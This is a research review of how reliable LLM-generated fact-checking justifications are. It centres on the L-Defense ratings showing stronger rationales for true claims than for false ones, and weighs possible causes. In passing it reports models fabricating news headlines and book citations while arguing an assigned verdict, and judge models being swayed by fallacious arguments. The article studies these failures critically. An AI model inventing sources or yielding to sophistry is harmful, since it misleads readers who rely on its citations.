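# How reliable are LLM-written justifications for fact-checking verdicts, and why do they differ for true and false claims?

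## What does an LLM produce when it justifies a fact-checking verdict?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true and telling readers why. Journalists at outlets such as Snopes and PolitiFact do this by hand, and a single statement can take them days. Automated fact-checking moves some of that work to software. Recent systems rely largely on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of text and then generate new text. For each statement, or claim, such a system returns a verdict, such as "supported" or "refuted", and a rationale (also called a justification or explanation), a short text giving reasons for the verdict.

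*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets out the tasks of a research competition, divides earlier work into five steps: spotting claims worth checking, looking up whether somebody has already checked them, retrieving evidence, verifying the claim, and writing the justification. The last step used to be a form of summarising. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an early system by Atanasova and colleagues picked a few sentences out of a finished fact-check, so it needed a journalist to have checked the claim already. A later system, JustiLM, wrote its justifications from retrieved documents and used the journalist's article only as an extra signal in training.

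### One claim through the pipeline

In this invented example, someone posts a claim about a fictional town: "Marlow Bay closed all its public libraries in 2023." A retrieval program searches a document collection and returns three passages.

- Passage A, from a council report of December 2023: "Three of the town's eleven library branches closed this year."
- Passage B, from a local newspaper of January 2024: "The central library will now open on Sundays as well."
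- Passage C, from a resident's blog: "Our library is gone. First the pool, now this."

The system's verdict is "refuted", and its rationale reads: "The claim is false. The council counts three closures among eleven branches (A), and the central library was still open in January 2024 (B)."

*Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) gives a real example with the same structure. The claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar for every share of a photograph of a sick boy. The verdict was "false", and the LLM's explanation cited three passages, one of which describes the post as a long-running scam.

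With the rationale, a resident of Marlow Bay can open passage A and read the number, whereas a bare label gives them nothing to check. *Show Me the Work* (2025) reports that professional fact-checkers also need explanations that they can replicate and verify, and that admit uncertainty and gaps in the information. Ordinary readers seem to find notes with added context more trustworthy than simple misinformation flags, according to the review *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025).

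It is less clear whether the extra text changes what people believe. In *Does Explanation Matter?* (2023), participants rated false Covid-19 headlines as slightly more accurate when the warning flag included an explanation than when it didn't. The result is marginal (p = 0.049) and concerns short flags, not LLM rationales, but it's a reason not to assume that explanations always help.

### Four ways to obtain a rationale

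The two sentences about Marlow Bay could have come about in several ways, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

In the simplest arrangement, the verdict comes before the justification. A classifier or the LLM itself labels the claim, and the LLM then receives the claim, the evidence and the label, and explains the label. Xing and colleagues designed their system to make a classifier's verdicts interpretable in this way, although their experiments used labels from the dataset. The explanation can't change the verdict, so if the classifier had wrongly labelled the library claim "supported", the LLM would have had to justify that label.

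The model can instead write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a justification roughly as the reasoning or explanation that the user sees before the answer, excluding any hidden reasoning. Text written first can influence the verdict, because the model generates the verdict with that text as part of its input, but it may not be what determined the verdict.

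A third method is assigned-verdict generation, in which the model is told which verdict to argue for. Entrants in the CheckThat! 2026 competition receive a claim, its known veracity and the documents the human fact-checker consulted, and their systems must generate a full article with citations. In *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT each claim with its correct label and treated the resulting explanations as roughly the best achievable. A researcher can also assign the incorrect label, which produces a wrong-side rationale. A rationale that argues for the correct verdict is called a correct-side rationale.

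Some systems assign the LLM each verdict in turn, so it writes one rationale for "true" and one for "false". In L-Defense, by Wang and colleagues, a small trained model scores every sentence in the collected news reports for how strongly it points towards each verdict. The LLM then explains why the claim is true using the ten sentences that point most strongly towards "true", and why it is false using the ten that point most strongly towards "false". In *CRAVE*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the LLM the same evidence both times and prompt it to cover direct evidence, semantic features, linguistic patterns and logical reasoning.

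In both systems, a second, smaller language model reads the two rationales and picks the verdict. The user sees the winning side's rationale, or both rationales in L-Defense when the verdict is "half" true. The approach depends on the rationale for the correct side usually being better, and both teams report that it is. The difference in evidence affects how to interpret this finding, because a weak rationale in L-Defense may only reflect weakness in the ten sentences it is based on.

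### Five meanings of "a good rationale"

"Better" is doing a lot of work in that last claim. A rationale can be well argued, in that its conclusion follows from its statements. It can be grounded, in that the supplied evidence backs every statement. Suppose a model has to argue that the library claim is true:

> "The council's report confirms library closures in 2023 (A), and a resident describes losing a branch (C). The town has therefore closed its libraries."

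The first sentence is grounded. The second doesn't follow, because the closure of some branches doesn't mean that all of them closed. A rationale for the right verdict might say, "The council's 2024 staff list names librarians at eight branches, so at least eight survived." The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise isn't grounded, because no passage mentions a staff list.

Xing and colleagues tested the accuracy of citations, one part of groundedness, by removing the citation marks for one evidence passage from an explanation and asking people which sentences should cite it. If the text uses its sources accurately, people should be able to put the marks back. The best of three models, a 2023 version of GPT-4, reached an average F1 of about 0.74. F1 combines the share of people's chosen sentences that were correct with the share of all correct sentences that they found, and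 a perfect score is 1. Some of the shortfall may be due to the annotators' own mistakes, and all three models are now old.

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's verdict. The model might have labelled the library claim "refuted" because claims containing the word "all" were usually false in its training data, and it might have done the same with the three passages blanked out. The original rationale, with its three branches out of eleven, would then be unfaithful, even though it would still be well argued and grounded.

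The usual test of faithfulness is to delete part of the input and see whether the answer changes. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) consider this test unreliable for LLMs because a model may answer from stored knowledge regardless of the input, or change its answer when only a comma is removed. Xing and colleagues, like many others in fact-checking, instead use "faithful" to mean grounded, or true to the source evidence.

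A persuasive rationale gets readers to accept its verdict. The wrong-side text about Marlow Bay might persuade anyone who doesn't open passage A, because it leaves out the number of branches. If it instead said "Three of eleven branches closed (A), so the town has closed its libraries," the verdict would be just as wrong and the inference just as bad, but readers could catch the mistake without looking anything up.

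Zhu and colleagues call this last quality error verifiability: how well a justification lets a reader tell whether the answer it defends is right or wrong. They measure it on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, not on fact-checks. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct from the question and answer alone, and then a rater judges it with the justification added. The cases fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was. The score, v_bal, is the plain average of the rater's accuracy with the justification across the groups:

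v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

The four groups are wrong answers that the rater at first accepted (FP) or rejected (TN), and right answers that the rater at first accepted (TP) or rejected (FN). v_bal weights the groups equally so that a rater can't score well by accepting everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who does this is 90% accurate but never catches an error. On v_bal, that rater scores 1 in two groups and 0 in the other two, which averages to 0.5, the level of chance.

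### Where the claims come from

Five datasets supply most of the claims in this line of research, and "false" doesn't mean quite the same thing in all of them.

*A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection* (2022) introduced two of the five datasets, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW. RAWFC has 2,012 claims from Snopes, in roughly equal numbers of false, half-true and true. LIAR-RAW has 12,590 claims from PolitiFact, rated on a six-step scale from "pants-fire" to "true". Both pair each claim with unvetted news reports.

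The HOVER dataset (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, *HoVer*, 2020) contains about 26,000 claims. Crowdworkers wrote them from question-and-answer pairs, and checking each claim requires facts from two to four Wikipedia articles. The unsupported claims are mostly altered versions of supported ones, with a word swapped or a negation added. Each claim is labelled either "supported" or "not supported". Jiang and colleagues had tried to separate refuted claims from those with too little information, but in a sample of 100, a further annotator matched the majority label only 63% of the time. Agreement was 90% after they merged the two categories. A "not supported" claim in HOVER has therefore not necessarily been shown to be false.

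*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) contains 87,026 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia text and tables, each labelled supported, refuted or not enough information. Missing evidence sometimes counts as refutation. For example, an article that calls Shakira Colombian and never mentions Canada refutes "Shakira is Canadian", because a reader of the article would feel misled by the claim.

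*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is closer to working journalism. It contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, each with a human-written justification and one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. Journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims, so most of the claims are labelled refuted. This skew inflates accuracy figures. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 66% on the 100 AVeriTeC claims used in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026).

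### How researchers score the text

A rationale is harder to score than a verdict, which can be checked against a dataset's label. The obvious method is to ask people. Wang and colleagues had ten volunteers rate explanations for 30 RAWFC claims on a scale of 1 to 5.

A rating depends on the rater. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a layperson but not a doctor. Even raters with the same task may use the scale differently. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, three annotators ranked three set-ups in the same order, but their agreement on 1-to-5 scores for comprehensiveness was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

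Human raters are also slow and expensive, so most teams use a judge model, an LLM that scores the rationales. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate misleadingness, informativeness, soundness and readability. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 1,000 samples on conciseness, informativeness, persuasiveness, readability and soundness. Neither list includes groundedness or faithfulness. Wang and colleagues define soundness as whether the explanation "seems valid and logical", which is close to persuasiveness. Their misleadingness score measures whether the explanation agrees with the claim's true label, so a rationale that argues for the correct verdict does well on it almost by definition.

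Judge models can give higher scores than people do. For explanations written with the correct label provided, ChatGPT gave an average soundness score of 4.77, while the ten volunteers gave 3.89, though the two mostly ranked the systems alike. Agreement with people was weaker in the human rights study, where each judge model's scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' average (0.16 to 0.33), even though the judge models agreed with one another much more than the annotators did. Agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two panels, and found correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers.

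The remaining option is to compare the rationale with what a professional fact-checker wrote, usually with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share. But a claim can be false for more than one reason. If the journalist refuted the library claim with the Sunday opening hours alone, a rationale based on the three closed branches would share almost no words with the journalist's text and be just as correct. In *Face the Facts!*, Russo, Menini and colleagues (2025) found that a model that used only some of the available arguments could diverge from the fact-checker's text and still be accurate.

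Three evaluators compared pairs of texts for 72 claims and largely found those from models without special training more informative than the fact-checkers' own, perhaps because the fact-checkers had written theirs to accompany a full article. Word overlap with the fact-checkers' text hardly reflects the errors that matter most. For example, changing "three" to "all" in a rationale about Marlow Bay would barely move its ROUGE score.

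## What is the evidence that rationales are stronger on the side of the truth?

Most of the direct evidence comes from a single table in an appendix. Wang and colleagues built L-Defense on the assumption that rationales for the correct verdict are better, and then tested this by having ChatGPT rate 400 rationales. On average, ChatGPT rated those for the correct verdict higher, but the gap was much smaller for false claims than for true ones.

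### From news reports to LLMs

The idea was originally about news reports. Wang and colleagues open with a false claim from the Chinese platform Weibo. Of the three reports that support it, two briefly discuss a risk that salt leads to cancer, and one just repeats the claim. A single report disputes it, with detailed evidence. A system that went by the number of reports on each side would wrongly accept the claim. The team assumed that reports on the side of the truth tend to be more informative and more soundly argued, so a system could go by their quality instead.

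They then extended the assumption to LLM-written rationales. They reasoned that if the evidence for the correct verdict is richer, an LLM made to argue for that verdict will produce a solid case, while one made to argue for the other verdict will produce a weak case containing inaccurate information. This doesn't necessarily follow, because LLMs are good at making thin evidence sound convincing. It needed a separate test, which is in the appendix.

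Zheng and colleagues state the idea in two slightly different ways in their paper on CRAVE. They first observe that the rationale that correctly reflects whether the claim is actually true or false is typically "more comprehensive and reasonable" than its competitor. Later they write that LLMs tend to reason strongly in support of true claims, while "for false claims, they generate weaker reasoning". The later statement might only mean that the case *for* a false claim is weak, which would repeat the first. But it could also mean that anything an LLM writes about a false claim is weaker, including a correct refutation.

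The team gives no measurement for either version. They used GPT-4's quality scores to compare prompts and didn't separate true claims from false ones.

### The L-Defense ratings

Wang and colleagues used the 200 claims in the RAWFC test set, of which 66 are false, 67 half-true and 67 true. An LLM wrote two rationales for each claim, one arguing that it was false and one that it was true. The instructions set a limit of 200 words and didn't require the model to rely entirely on the evidence sentences, so it could also use what it already knew about the claim.

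ChatGPT then scored every rationale from 1 to 5 on informativeness (whether it adds something new, such as background or context) and soundness (whether it seems valid and logical).

| Claim is actually | Informativeness, arguing "false" | Informativeness, arguing "true" | Soundness, arguing "false" | Soundness, arguing "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False (66) | 4.06 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 3.88 |
| Half-true (67) | 3.98 | 4.28 | 4.09 | 4.10 |
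| True (67) | 3.85 | 4.46 | 3.92 | 4.45 |

Rationales for the correct side score higher in all four comparisons that have one. For true claims, the gap is 0.61 points on informativeness and 0.53 on soundness. For false claims, it is only 0.11 and 0.33.

All the averages lie between 3.85 and 4.46. This judge gives even a typical wrong-side rationale almost 4 out of 5, so it is weak only compared with the rationale for the correct side.

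### Three readings of the same table

"Rationales are stronger on the side of the truth" can mean at least three things:

- **The correct side beats the wrong side.** For the false claim that Marlow Bay closed all its libraries, the refutation should be the better text.
- **Arguing "true" beats arguing "false", whatever the facts.** The text defending the library claim would then have an advantage even though the claim is false.
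- **The correct side's lead is wider for true claims than for false ones.** The refutation of the library claim might still win, but by less than the defence of a true claim would.

The first reading has the most support. If true and false claims count equally, the correct side leads by an average of 0.36 points for informativeness ((0.61 + 0.11) / 2) and 0.43 points for soundness ((0.53 + 0.33) / 2).

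Testing the second reading requires subtracting the lead on false claims, because the rationale arguing "true" scores lower there. Arguing "true" gains (0.61 − 0.11) / 2 = 0.25 points for informativeness and (0.53 − 0.33) / 2 = 0.10 for soundness. This advantage is smaller than the advantage of being right, and much smaller for soundness.

The third reading also fits the table, since 0.61 is more than 0.11 and 0.53 is more than 0.33. But this isn't a separate finding. Call the bonus for being correct *c* and the bonus for arguing "true" *t*. On a true claim, the correct side is also the side arguing "true", so it gets both bonuses. On a false claim, the wrong side gets *t*:

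lead on true claims = c + t

lead on false claims = c − t

For informativeness, 0.36 + 0.25 gives the 0.61 in the table and 0.36 − 0.25 gives the 0.11. The lead is wider for true claims exactly when *t* is positive, so a wider lead for true claims also implies an average bonus for arguing "true". The scores for true and false claims are not enough to distinguish the two.

The half-true claims help a little. Neither side is correct there, so *c* drops out and any difference between the two sides should reflect only the bonus for arguing "true". The estimates above predict a difference of 0.25 points for informativeness and 0.10 for soundness, and the actual differences are 0.30 and 0.01. Texts arguing "true" therefore seem to get higher marks for informativeness, perhaps on any kind of claim, but there is little sign of a general bonus for soundness.

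The gap on false claims is narrow mainly because correct refutations score lower, not because the LLM is especially good at defending falsehoods. Wrong-side rationales score about the same whether they attack a true claim (3.85 and 3.92) or defend a false one (3.95 and 3.88). Correct-side rationales score 4.46 and 4.45 when they defend true claims, but only 4.06 and 4.21 when they refute false ones. These lower scores for refutations fit the broader version of the statement by Zheng and colleagues, in which even a correct refutation is weaker.

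The rationale for a claim is therefore a better guide to whether the claim is true than the rationale against it. Rationales arguing "true" score 0.51 points higher for informativeness and 0.57 higher for soundness when the claim is true than when it is false. Rationales arguing "false" score only 0.21 and 0.29 points higher when the claim is false than when it is true.

### What the gap looks like in a pair of texts

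Wang and colleagues print several pairs of rationales. One pair concerns the false claim that the US Supreme Court had ruled against Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, on impeachment. Snopes traced the claim to a December 2019 blog post whose text didn't support the "landmark decision" in its headline.

When ChatGPT was told to argue that the claim was true, it had no ruling to cite. It wrote that Pelosi had called Amy Coney Barrett an "illegitimate Supreme Court justice", that this indicated a disagreement between Pelosi and the Court, and that the disagreement suggested the Court had ruled against Pelosi. It added that Pelosi hadn't ruled out impeaching President Trump again to delay filling a vacancy on the Court. It said it was therefore "reasonable to conclude" that the claim was true.

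The news reports may well support each premise, but a politician's criticism of a judge doesn't show that the court has ruled on anything. The remarks also date from 2020, months after the blog post. A reader could spot the bad inference without opening any of the sources, which makes this a good example of a weak rationale for the wrong verdict.

The correct-side rationale is better, but by less than one might hope. According to the rationale, none of its evidence sentences mentions such a ruling, and what they do mention, including Joe Biden's position on adding judges to the Court and a ruling about the president's financial records, doesn't concern impeachment. Its verdict of false is therefore based on the absence of evidence for the claim. It never mentions the blog post, so a reader doesn't learn where the story came from.

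The team's second example is less convincing. It concerns the true claim that lions killed and ate a suspected poacher near South Africa's Kruger National Park in February 2018. The correct-side rationale cites reports of illegal hunting in the park, a dead man's family seeking help, and three hunters surprised by an elephant. The mention of an elephant suggests that at least some of this material comes from a different incident. The wrong-side rationale notes that its sentences discuss poaching but don't mention a lion killing a poacher, and concludes that the claim is false.

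Wang and colleagues present this pair as another case where the truthful side is more informative and more sound. It is more informative, but its argument seems to rest partly on the wrong death, one involving an elephant rather than lions. A judge who already knew that lions had killed someone could easily overlook this. The wrong-side text may also be describing its own evidence accurately, although missing evidence is a poor reason to call a claim false.

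### How much weight the ratings can bear

Wang and colleagues don't report significance tests for these ratings or how much the scores varied between claims. If we guess that the difference between the two rationales for a claim had a standard deviation of 1 point, then with 66 or 67 claims the standard error of an average lead would be about 0.12. Researchers usually want a difference of around two standard errors, or about 0.24 here, before they rule out chance. The leads on true claims would easily exceed that, and so would the 0.33 lead for soundness on false claims. The 0.11 lead for informativeness on false claims wouldn't, and it would fall slightly short even if the standard deviation were half as large.

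It is less certain that the gap is wider for true claims than that a gap exists, because the first finding depends on the difference between two uncertain gaps. Under the same guess, the standard error of that difference is about 0.17, so the difference for informativeness (0.50) would be statistically significant, but the difference for soundness (0.20) wouldn't.

An average lead also doesn't mean the correct side has the stronger rationale in every pair. Wang and colleagues write that the two rationales will "always" differ in strength, but they don't report how many of the 200 pairs had the stronger rationale on the correct side.

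#### The evidence may have been lopsided

The component that chose separate evidence sentences for each side had learned from verdict labels. In training, it adjusted its sentence scores so that their sum over all of a claim's sentences matched the claim's label. It had no labels for the test claims, but it had learned what the reports around true and false claims tend to look like, well enough to reach an F1 of about 51% on the three verdicts by itself.

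If this component correctly rates a claim as probably false, the ten sentences it selects as the best support for "true" may be neutral filler. Wang and colleagues themselves expect the LLM to write an "inconsistent or untenable" rationale for a verdict that no evidence supports. The ratings would then differ between the two sides even if the LLM argued equally well for both with the sentences it received.

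One of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When they replaced the chosen sentences with random ones, the whole system's F1 (using Llama 2 to write the rationales) fell from about 60% to 56%, still above the 52% it reached without any rationales. So rationales written from random sentences still carried useful information about the verdict. However, the experiment measured verdicts, not the quality of the rationales. Rating the rationales written from random sentences would have been a more direct check, but the team doesn't report doing so.

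#### The judge may have known the answer

ChatGPT may have seen many of the Snopes claims discussed in its training data. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the claim, without evidence, its average recall over the three verdicts was 49%, compared with about 33% for guessing. A judge that partly remembers the lion story may rate the text that agrees with its memory as more "valid and logical". The soundness scores would then partly measure whether the judge agrees with the conclusion. The judge can easily score on that basis, because the printed rationales state which verdict they support.

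ChatGPT, the judge, could also have been given the answer more directly. Elsewhere in the paper, it scored explanations for misleadingness, which can't be done properly without the claim's true label. The prompt for scoring the soundness of the 400 rationales may have included that label too.

A model may also favour text it wrote itself. For this reason, *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) used six human annotators instead of ChatGPT to score explanations that ChatGPT had written. This bias matters less when comparing the two sides of a claim, because the same model wrote both rationales, so the bias should raise both scores and leave the gap much the same. On a sample of 30 claims, ChatGPT in fact gave L-Defense's explanations slightly higher soundness scores when Llama 2 had written them than when ChatGPT had (4.67 against 4.60), while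 the human volunteers scored ChatGPT's higher (3.52 against 3.37).

It's also unclear how well LLMs can judge the strength of an argument. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave several models arguments for and against a policy. Earlier research had classed each argument as strong or weak, so a model that could tell them apart should have leaned towards the side with the strong argument. On drilling, only o3-mini and a Mistral model did so, and only in some conditions. On the other topic, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

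A judge that knows the answer can still be persuaded by a bad argument for the other side. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly and on which a bare false statement hadn't changed its answer. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the false answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4 avoided switching to the false answer in 71% of cases on average, but in only 39% when the arguments appealed to authority. DeepSeek-V3 avoided switching in 90% of cases on average. An older judge model could therefore overrate wrong-side rationales as well as correct-side ones, and it's hard to tell which error is larger.

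Human raters could have settled some of this, but the ten volunteers in the L-Defense study rated only the explanations that each system finally presented and never compared the two sides for the same claim. People also may not see the same gap. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments on advice about reasoning questions. They found only limited evidence that an advisor persuades people better when arguing for something true.

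### A follow-up with the same evidence for both sides

The closest thing to a replication comes from the L-Defense researchers. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) introduces a successor, G-Defense, which splits a claim into sub-claims and has an LLM argue for and against each one. G-Defense retrieves the five sentences closest in meaning to each sub-claim and gives the LLM the same five for both sides, so the choice of evidence can no longer favour one side.

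The team repeated the rating study on the RAWFC test set, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and GPT-3.5 did so both with and without an instruction not to reveal the verdict it was arguing for. Rationales for the correct side generally scored higher with both models and both prompts. For true claims, Llama 3.1's rationales for the correct side scored 4.15 for informativeness and 4.33 for soundness, while those for the wrong side scored 3.57 on both. These gaps of 0.58 and 0.76 are at least as large as most of those in the original table.

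This is decent support for the first reading. If the gap persists when both sides argue from the same sentences, lopsided evidence can't be its only cause, and neither can openly stated verdicts. The objection about the judge still applies, since GPT-4 is at least as likely as ChatGPT to have been trained on old Snopes claims. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 may have been trained on similar claims. They ran significance tests on G-Defense's verdicts but report none for these ratings.

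The asymmetry between true and false claims appears here too. The researchers describe the correct side as "consistently" better for true claims but only "usually" better for false ones, with the two sides closer together on half-true claims. The design of G-Defense may exaggerate this difference, because the system splits claims into sub-claims while the researchers sort rationales by the label of the whole claim. For example, it might split the library claim into "Marlow Bay closed libraries in 2023", which is true, and "the closures covered every library", which is false. If the ratings cover rationales for sub-claims, as the prompts suggest, then a text denying that Marlow Bay closed any libraries would count as correct-side, because the original claim is false. Such texts would lower the correct side's scores on false claims. True claims would mostly avoid this problem, because most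 of their sub-claims are also true.

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) provides some evidence of an asymmetry from an experiment in which models from the GPT and GLM families judged claims without being assigned a side. Both were generally more accurate on true claims than on false ones. In a number of cases the models reached the right verdict through incorrect reasoning, and a considerable portion of these cases involved false claims. This is consistent with the lower scores for correct refutations in the L-Defense table, but the models here chose their own verdicts, and the portion alone doesn't show whether incorrect reasoning was more common for false claims than for true ones.

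A better test would probably ask people to choose between two rationales instead of scoring each one. In the G-Defense study, five annotators scored explanations from several systems for 30 claims. Their agreement on the scores was barely above the chance level of 0, at 0.10 for informativeness and 0.13 for soundness. They agreed far more on how the systems ranked, at 0.66 and 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. With raters like these, differences in how each person scores could easily hide a gap of a few tenths of a point, but asking them to choose between two texts might still reveal it.

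No independent team appears to have repeated the rating study, and nobody seems to have run it with a model released in 2025 or 2026. A mid-2023 version of ChatGPT and the smallest Llama 2 model generated the original rationales, and the newest model in the follow-up, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. A stronger model might widen the gap by writing better rationales for the correct side, or close it by writing more plausible ones for the wrong side, including for the claim about Pelosi and the Supreme Court.

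## Why would rationales for true and false claims differ in quality?

At least seven things could produce the gap in the L-Defense ratings, but they would not all produce the same gap. A cause that produces only *c*, the bonus for being correct, would give the correct side the same lead on true and false claims. If a cause produced only *t*, the bonus for arguing "true", defences of false claims would be better than refutations of them, which doesn't match the ratings. So either one cause produces both bonuses or there are several causes.

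### Direct records and arguments from absence

Suppose Marlow Bay closes its swimming pool. The closure leaves a council minute, a notice on the door and probably a story in the local paper. If someone invents the closure, nobody writes an article to say the pool is still open. A rationale refuting the claim then has to argue that the pool probably didn't close because no source mentions a closure, and a rationale defending the claim has nothing to cite either.

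This predicts that defences of true claims will be stronger than the other three kinds of text, which is roughly the pattern in the L-Defense ratings. It would produce both *c* and *t*.

An argument from absence can be strong if a true claim would probably have left a record. Let *d* be the probability that a search would find a record if the claim were true, and assume that a false claim leaves no record. Finding nothing is then 1/(1 − *d*) times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. For a US Supreme Court ruling on impeachment, *d* might be 0.95, which makes the ratio 20. For a rumour about one resident's library card, *d* might be 0.2, which makes it only 1.25. A good refutation would therefore explain why a record should exist. In refuting the Pelosi claim, ChatGPT didn't explain this and only reported that the sentences it had didn't mention a ruling.

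Some designers forbid such arguments. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns an LLM's knowledge into an encyclopedia and then checks it, tells its judge model never to treat missing evidence as refutation. Without this rule, the judge confuses "the evidence doesn't mention this" with "the evidence refutes this" and labels too many claims false. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) has the verifier start from non-acceptance and return "support" only when the evidence justifies it. Under *LLMpedia*'s rule, the invented pool closure would be labeled "insufficient", so there would be no refutation to rate. The size of the gap may therefore depend partly on which labels a dataset allows.

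Passage A refutes the library claim directly, but many false claims come with real documents that seem to support them. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) tested fact-checking models on 84 false claims that misrepresent genuine studies. When the models read the passages that had inspired a claim, they mostly labelled it "supported". For claims like these, a model arguing for the wrong verdict has plenty to cite, so the gap should shrink or even reverse.

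The G-Defense follow-up doesn't settle whether this explanation is correct, because the five sentences that both sides share can still include a direct report of a true event but nothing about an invented one. If refutations stayed weaker even when the evidence directly contradicted every false claim, that would count against the explanation.

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for verdicts from models that relied on built-in knowledge. High-quality, curated evidence helped more than smarter models did. But these results combine true and false claims.

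### What the training data repeats

A model can also write from memory, and the L-Defense prompts allowed this. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* hypothesises that true claims are more likely than false ones to appear in training data, which would make false claims harder to assess. If so, a model defending a true claim could add dates, places and names that appeared many times in its training data. To refute a false claim, it would need to have been trained on a debunking, or at least on enough about the subject to improvise one.

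If memory explains the gap, it should be widest for claims about heavily reported events and disappear for claims about fictional towns. It should also be larger for informativeness than for soundness, because memory supplies detail rather than logic. The estimates of *t* for informativeness and soundness fit this pattern, but the difference between them could easily be noise.

However, fact-checkers tend to pick claims that have spread widely, so the training data may contain both the falsehood and several articles debunking it. A model refuting a famous hoax could therefore have more to draw on than one defending a dull but true statement about a state budget.

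Having more to draw on also doesn't guarantee that a model will cite sources a reader can check. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) told three models whether each of 12 political statements was true or false. The models then had to prove or disprove each statement with headlines from ten named news outlets, without access to a search engine. A news search found nothing similar to 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 headlines, or to 1,795 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 1,805. The search looked at only ten results per headline, so it may have missed some real articles, but it's very unlikely to have missed most of them. The models invented sources even though they were arguing for the correct verdict. The team doesn't report true and false statements separately, so we can't tell whether the inventions were worse for one kind.

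### What the model already takes to be true

A model may write better rationales for verdicts it already believes, meaning those it gives consistently when shown no evidence. It can argue for such a verdict much as it would have if no verdict had been assigned, but it may hedge, undercut its own case or refuse when the assigned verdict contradicts its belief. Claims that the model is confidently wrong about can test this explanation, because on those claims it should write the better rationale for the wrong verdict.

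The difference is most visible in refusals. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) told the smallest version of Llama 3.1 to write passages supporting and refuting 500 AVeriTeC claims. It refused at least once for 94 claims when told to support them, but for only two when told to refute them. For example, it declined to support "5G causes COVID-19". Safety training may explain this better than the model treating the claims as false, since many of the refusals concerned sensitive topics. The model could also argue both sides of a claim. It supported a story about Sean Connery turning down an Apple commercial by citing a "2008 biography" of Steve Jobs by Walter Isaacson (the real one came out in 2011). When told to refute the story, it called it a popular myth.

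In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models keep such beliefs when given evidence against them. They asked seven models about each claim repeatedly without evidence, and counted a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. If the verdict was right, they supplied misleading evidence, which GPT-4o had produced by swapping names or reversing the meaning of genuine evidence. If the verdict was wrong, they supplied the genuine evidence. The persistence rate is the share of right verdicts that the models kept after seeing the misleading evidence, and the correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts that they corrected after seeing the genuine evidence.

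| Model | Persistence, confident | Correction, confident | Correction, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% | 60.0% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% | 47.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 26.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 24.7% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% | 40.2% |

All seven models were harder to correct when they were confident, though the difference was tiny for Mistral-7B. This suggests that a model's belief affects how it uses evidence but does not dominate. Llama 3 8B, for example, changed a confident and correct verdict 70% of the time when the evidence contradicted it.

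Adding the two rates and subtracting 1 gives a margin, which is positive if genuine evidence corrects a model more often than misleading evidence fools it. For confident verdicts, DeepSeek-V3 has a margin of 0.717 + 0.408 − 1 = 0.125. Gemini's margin is almost exactly zero, and the other five models have negative margins. Larger models seem to do better. With confident and uncertain verdicts combined, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a margin of 0.50, while the 8B version's was well below zero.

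Another result counts against belief as an explanation of the L-Defense pattern. Most verdicts that were both confident and correct were refutations (86% for Mistral-7B and over 59% for each of the other models). If rationales simply improved with the model's confidence, models should write their best ones when refuting false claims, and the correct side's lead in the ratings should be wider for false claims than for true ones, but it is narrower. However, the percentages depend on how many of the claims were false, and Sun and colleagues tested verdicts, not explanations. Belief still looks like a plausible source of *c* but a poor source of *t*.

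### Deduction and abduction

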